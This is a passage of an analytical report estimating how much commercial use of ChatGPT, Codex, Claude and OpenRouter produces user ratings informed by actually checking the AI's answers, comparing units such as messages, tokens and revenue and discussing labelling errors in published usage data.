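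The price of moving data doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to switching AI providers. Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, so a customer who takes a long conversation to a rival loses that discount. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested one pair of models and found that, without the discount on either side, sending the conversation to the rival cost 44% to 47% less than sending it to the original provider again. The need to test a new model may be part of what keeps customers from switching, and a company with labelled cases on file can do that testing cheaply.

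### Buying on brand, bundling or security

Many purchases may have little to do with tests of accuracy. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* attributes OpenAI's lead among large companies to its early start, trust in its brand and connections with other software. In Morning Consult's survey, Microsoft Copilot was approved or in use at 73% of the largest companies, compared with 47% for Google's Gemini. Microsoft already supplies office software to many such companies, which makes Copilot easy to add. The survey doesn't show how many chose it for that reason, and a company can approve a tool without relying on it.

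Security was almost as important to these buyers as accuracy. At the largest companies, 75% called security and privacy very important, compared with 78% for accuracy, a difference within the survey's margin of error of 4 percentage points. Decision makers who had changed their setup mentioned security about as often as quality.

A company can account for both security and accuracy by excluding vendors that don't meet its security rules and testing the rest. For example, a wholesaler might refuse to send its invoices outside Europe and still compare three models that meet this condition. If only one vendor qualifies, the wholesaler can still test whether the model reads invoices better than its clerks do. If it signs without testing, the purchase is evidence that the vendor met the security rules, but it hardly shows that the model gets the amounts right.

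## Estimating how much commercial use meets the conditions

A wholesaler can learn how well a model does one job by marking 500 invoices. To estimate how much of a whole product's use could produce ratings that track correctness, we have to combine published figures on what people use AI for with guesses about how often they check the results. The estimates range from about 5% to nearly 50% of use, largely because some figures count messages and others count the amount of text processed.

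### The formula

The estimate is a sum over every kind of task:

share of use that users check = Σ *w* × *e* × *c*

Here *w* is the task's share of all use, *e* is the chance that its output is easy to check, and *c* is the chance that the user checks such an output. Checking includes seeing the result, as when someone follows instructions for fixing a printer and it starts working. If unit conversions made up 10% of use and were always easy to check, and users checked a fifth of them, these conversions would add 2 percentage points to the estimate.

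The total is an upper limit on how much use could produce informative ratings, because people who check an answer can still miss the error or approve the answer anyway. AI companies publish figures for *w*, but *e* and *c* are mostly guesswork.

### How the unit changes the answer

In an invented example, 95 people use an AI product to chat and five use it as a coding agent. Each chat user sends 100 messages a month, gets 300 tokens in reply to each, and pays €10. Each agent user sends 200 messages, gets 20,000 tokens in reply to each, and pays €100.

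| Unit | Chat | Coding agent | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Messages | 9,500 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Revenue | €950 | €500 | 34% |
| Tokens | 2.85 million | 20 million | 88% |

If the programmers check 90% of the agent's work and the chat users check nothing, the two groups together check 9% of the month's messages but 79% of its tokens.

Real products show similar gaps. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts used Codex in the 28 days to 11 June 2026, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens. The average Codex user therefore got at least about 20 times as much text from it as the average ChatGPT user got from ChatGPT. In business accounts, 17.3% of users used Codex, which produced 63.3% of the tokens.

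Even within one profession and one unit, the result depends on the method of averaging. Codex produced 26.8% of output tokens for the average engineer with a business account, but 88.3% of all those engineers' output tokens combined, because a minority of heavy users generated most of the text.

### ChatGPT messages in June 2025

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used AI models to sort about 1.1 million messages from personal accounts by topic. Programming made up only 4.2%. Information-seeking and practical guidance together made up almost half, and a share of about 24% for information-seeking is used in the calculation here.

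Suppose that all code and all facts are cheap to check, that nothing else is, and that users check 90% of the code. If they check 5% of the facts, the total is

0.90 × 4.2% + 0.05 × 24% = 5.0%

If users check 50% of the facts, the share rises to about 16%. The 90% is a guess based on programmers normally running their code. People opened a source for 1% of Google's AI summaries and 26% of answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so 5% is a plausible rate for checking facts and 50% is on the high side.

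The estimates depend far more on the checking rate for facts than on the rate for code. Lowering the rate for code from 90% to 50% would reduce either estimate by less than 2 points, while raising the rate for facts from 5% to 50% adds 11 points.

Both estimates count none of the other 72% of messages as meeting the conditions, which is too strict. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to change text they supplied, and someone who wrote an email can quickly see whether a shorter version keeps their meaning. Such edits make up roughly a fifth of all messages. Some practical guidance also has a visible result. The table adds both, with invented rates for how often they are easy to check and how often users check them.

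| Task | Share of messages | Cheap to check | Checked if cheap | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.2% | 100% | 90% | 3.8% |
| Seeking information | 24% | 100% | 5% to 50% | 1.2% to 12% |
| Editing the user's own text | 20% | 75% | 60% | 9% |
| Practical guidance, except tutoring | 15% | 30% | 80% | 3.6% |
| **Total** | | | | **18% to 28%** |

The extra 13 points come mostly from edits, where the user judges style and meaning rather than facts. Even counting these, users would leave more than 70% of messages unchecked.

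People sent about 2.6 billion messages a day through personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2025, so even 5% would be roughly 130 million checked answers a day. A developer that could tell which answers users had checked would have plenty of informative ratings to learn from. But if the developer counts every rating equally, ratings from the other 95% of messages can easily outweigh the informative ones.

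### Updating the ChatGPT estimate

OpenAI now publishes usage figures regularly. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) covers personal accounts from July 2024 to September 2026, and *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides the data files. An analyst can update the estimate by replacing the two June 2025 shares with the latest month's. The published topics include "technical help", which is broader than programming, so using it in place of the 4.2% would overstate the share of code.

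The data leave out Codex and business accounts. This matters more than it did in 2025, because programmers have been moving from chat to agents. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from personal ChatGPT accounts. The chat figures could therefore show a decline in programming even if total use of AI for programming grew.

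Other changes have been modest. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026. Multimedia was the fastest-growing use and made up 7.8% of messages. It includes making pictures, which users can judge at a glance, and analysing them, where an error may be as hard to spot as one in a written answer.

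The estimate for messages isn't very sensitive to shifts of this size. If programming has fallen to 2% of messages and information-seeking has risen to 30%, then at the same checking rates users would check 3% to 17% of messages, compared with 5% to 16% before. Better measurement of how often people check facts would improve the estimate much more than newer topic shares would.

### Claude in chat and through the API

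Anthropic's Claude has a different mix of users. Anthropic (2026) found that tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on its chat website, Claude.ai, in February 2026. If users checked the answers in 90% of those conversations, these tasks alone would bring the estimate to about 32% of all conversations, six times the low estimate for ChatGPT.

A later report gives a smaller share for a related category. Anthropic classified spring 2026 conversations in chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, by what Claude produced. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations, and explanations made up 17%. If we treat all the explanations as facts, the usual rates give estimates of 16% and 24%.

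Part of the gap between 32% and 16% probably comes from the labels. Someone who asks why their program crashes has a computing task, but Claude's output is an explanation. The reports also cover different months and products. Editions are hard to compare even when their labels sound the same. Anthropic put coding at 36% of its sample in a September 2025 report. In the February 2026 data, computing tasks make up 35% of Claude.ai conversations, yet Anthropic says their share there has fallen by 18% since August 2025. An 18% fall from 36% would leave about 30%, so these figures can't all measure the same thing.

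Meanwhile, the share of computing tasks rose by 14% in Anthropic's API, the service other software uses to send requests to Claude. Much of this work comes from Claude Code, which divides a job into many small requests. Anthropic labels each request as a separate task, so a single job can appear in the data dozens of times.

This makes API requests a poor unit for estimating how many answers people check. If a programmer asks for one new feature and Claude Code makes 40 requests to build it, the programmer may test the feature once and never see most of the 40 answers. In other API work, such as sorting sales leads or answering billing questions, a program may use the answer without anyone reading it. The company running the program may still learn whether the customer's problem went away, but it needs its own records because no user is there to rate the answer.

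### Firms, measured by tokens

Businesses use AI agents much more than individuals do. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex accounted for 64% of the output tokens that business customers generated with ChatGPT and Codex in June 2026. Coding and "system or agent operations", such as setting up and running software, made up nearly 75% of messages to agents.

If those two categories also made up 75% of Codex's tokens, they would account for 48% of all tokens. If 90% of that is checked, the share is 43%. If facts make up 24% of ChatGPT tokens, the same as their share of messages in the personal-account estimate, they add 0.4 to 4 points. The total is about 44% to 48%.

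This estimate depends almost entirely on how often users check code. If employees properly check only 30% of what the agents do, the lower figure drops from 44% to 15%. That is realistic because agents can write code faster than people can review it, as He and colleagues found at one software company.

We can make a similar estimate for personal accounts by adding Codex to ChatGPT. If 75% of Codex's tokens are again for coding and operations, and ChatGPT's tokens divide among topics as its messages did in June 2025, users would check 15% to 24% of tokens.

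| Use | Unit | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts, June 2025 | Messages | 5% | 16% |
| ChatGPT and Codex, personal accounts, June 2026 | Output tokens | 15% | 24% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations | 16% | 24% |
| ChatGPT and Codex, business accounts, June 2026 | Output tokens | 44% | 48% |

The high and low estimates differ only in their assumption about how often people check facts. The true figures could easily lie outside that range, which isn't a margin of error.

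Data from the marketplace OpenRouter give a result close to the one for businesses. According to *State of AI*, programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November. If users checked 90% of the programming tokens, they would check at least 45% of all tokens, even with factual answers left out of the count.

But OpenRouter's token count includes both the text users send and the text models produce. The average request contains more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens. Coding requests often include more than 20,000 input tokens because the software sends parts of the existing code along with the question. On average, programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. If programming accounts for half of all tokens and its requests are 3.5 times as long as others, it makes up about 22% of requests. Users would then check about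 20% of requests instead of 45% of tokens.

In Anthropic's data on work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation takes about a fifth as many. One app therefore counts as much as 15 or more explanations in a token total, even if a wrong explanation would do more harm than a bug in the app.

### Which unit matters to a developer

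A developer has a financial reason to fix errors if customers who notice them would spend less. Incentives are therefore best judged by revenue, specifically the revenue the developer would lose if customers caught more errors. In the invented product above, coding accounted for 34% of revenue but only 10% of messages. A company that wanted to keep its customers would have good reason to work on the coding agent first, even if most of its users never used it.

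Token counts are a reasonable substitute for revenue when customers pay by the token, but they can be misleading when models have different prices. In late October 2026, OpenRouter's weekly list of its ten most used models included free versions of two models. These free versions accounted for about 15% of the top ten's tokens, though their users paid nothing. OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure users or spending.

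With a monthly subscription, extra tokens add to the developer's costs but not its revenue. Someone who pays €20 a month might send 95 messages about recipes and five about a spreadsheet for work. Splitting the payment evenly across messages assigns only €1 to the spreadsheet, yet the user may cancel if the formulas are wrong and hardly care if a recipe turns out badly. To find out which errors put revenue at risk, the developer would have to study why people cancel or spend less, rather than how they divide their messages.

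Published data provide only limited evidence about revenue. *State of AI* reports that Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming through OpenRouter for most of the period it studied, but this doesn't show how much of all spending went to programming. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled after March 2026 while its revenue per token fell by about 60%, which would mean that revenue grew by roughly 20%. But he also estimates that revenue grew by 29% a month for four months, which would nearly triple it, so the figures probably don't all cover the same period or the same kind of revenue.

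Message counts matter more for other purposes. Users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to individual answers, so a company that trains on these ratings may be training mostly on ordinary chat even if coding agents produce most of its tokens. The number of messages is also a better guide to how often people receive advice they can't judge. Developers may work hard to make their coding agents accurate because programmers notice failures and pay well, but this protects a tenant with a legal question only indirectly.

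### What the categories hide

The same category can include both answers that are easy to check and answers that are hard to check. Chatterji and colleagues illustrate the difference between their two largest non-writing categories with a runner who asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times (seeking information) or a personal training plan (practical guidance). The runner can look up the times in a minute but may need months to find out whether the plan works, and even then won't know whether another plan would have been better. But information-seeking also includes questions about current events, which one source may not settle.

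Writing tasks can involve many factual claims. A friendlier version of an email may contain none, but a report on a competitor can contain dozens. Documents and reports were the most common output of work conversations with Claude in spring 2026, at 20%. Users can judge their tone and structure by reading them, but must look elsewhere to check the figures. Chatterji and colleagues also count summaries and translations as writing. A user who hasn't read the original document can't tell what a summary left out, and someone who doesn't know Portuguese can't judge a translation into it.

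Coding covers a similar range. Users ask Codex to explain existing code as well as write new code, and running a program doesn't show whether the explanation was right. Johnston and colleagues' category for writing code includes both one-line changes and entire applications. An assumed 90% checking rate may suit a one-line change, but an application can work in every case the user tries and still contain a security flaw.

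Users are also giving agents larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues took a small sample of Codex users with personal accounts and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Coding's share of tokens could therefore keep rising while a smaller part of the code is easy to check. An analyst who updated only the shares would wrongly conclude that ratings were becoming more informative.

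Chatterji and colleagues classified about 11% of ChatGPT messages as expressing feelings or views without asking for information or a task. Replies to these messages contain little to check. Leaving these messages out raises the estimates for ChatGPT from 5% and 16% to about 6% and 18%. The change would be larger on OpenRouter, where roleplay makes up about half of the tokens that open models process.

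### Who labels the data

Companies that sell or host the AI produced all of these labels, usually with AI models of their own. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. OpenAI also uses AI models to sort messages, so that its researchers don't have to read private conversations. This protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the messages and correcting the labels.

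Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on public conversations. Johnston and colleagues compared one of theirs with the job titles of a small sample of employees. That classifier labelled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. This supports the broad division between developers and others, but doesn't show that the classifier can separate code that users will run from questions about code.

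Even small labelling errors can make the reported shares too high or too low. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of programming messages but mislabels 1% of everything else as programming. If it reports a programming share of 4.2%, the true share is about 3.6%. With the same error rates, a category that covers half of all messages would be reported as 45.5%.

OpenRouter labels a random 0.25% of requests using no more than the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, which may be only about 1% of a long coding request. *State of AI* leaves requests without a clear category out of most of its analyses, which can make the remaining shares look larger. It also notes that consistent labels became available only in May 2025, so the 11% figure for programming in early 2025 is less reliable than the later one.

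OpenAI (2026) excludes users who say they are under 18 and those who have opted out of letting the company train on their data. People who opt out may be more likely to discuss medical, legal or confidential business matters. If so, the published figures understate the share of questions whose answers users are least able to check. OpenAI also adds a little random noise to the figures to protect privacy.
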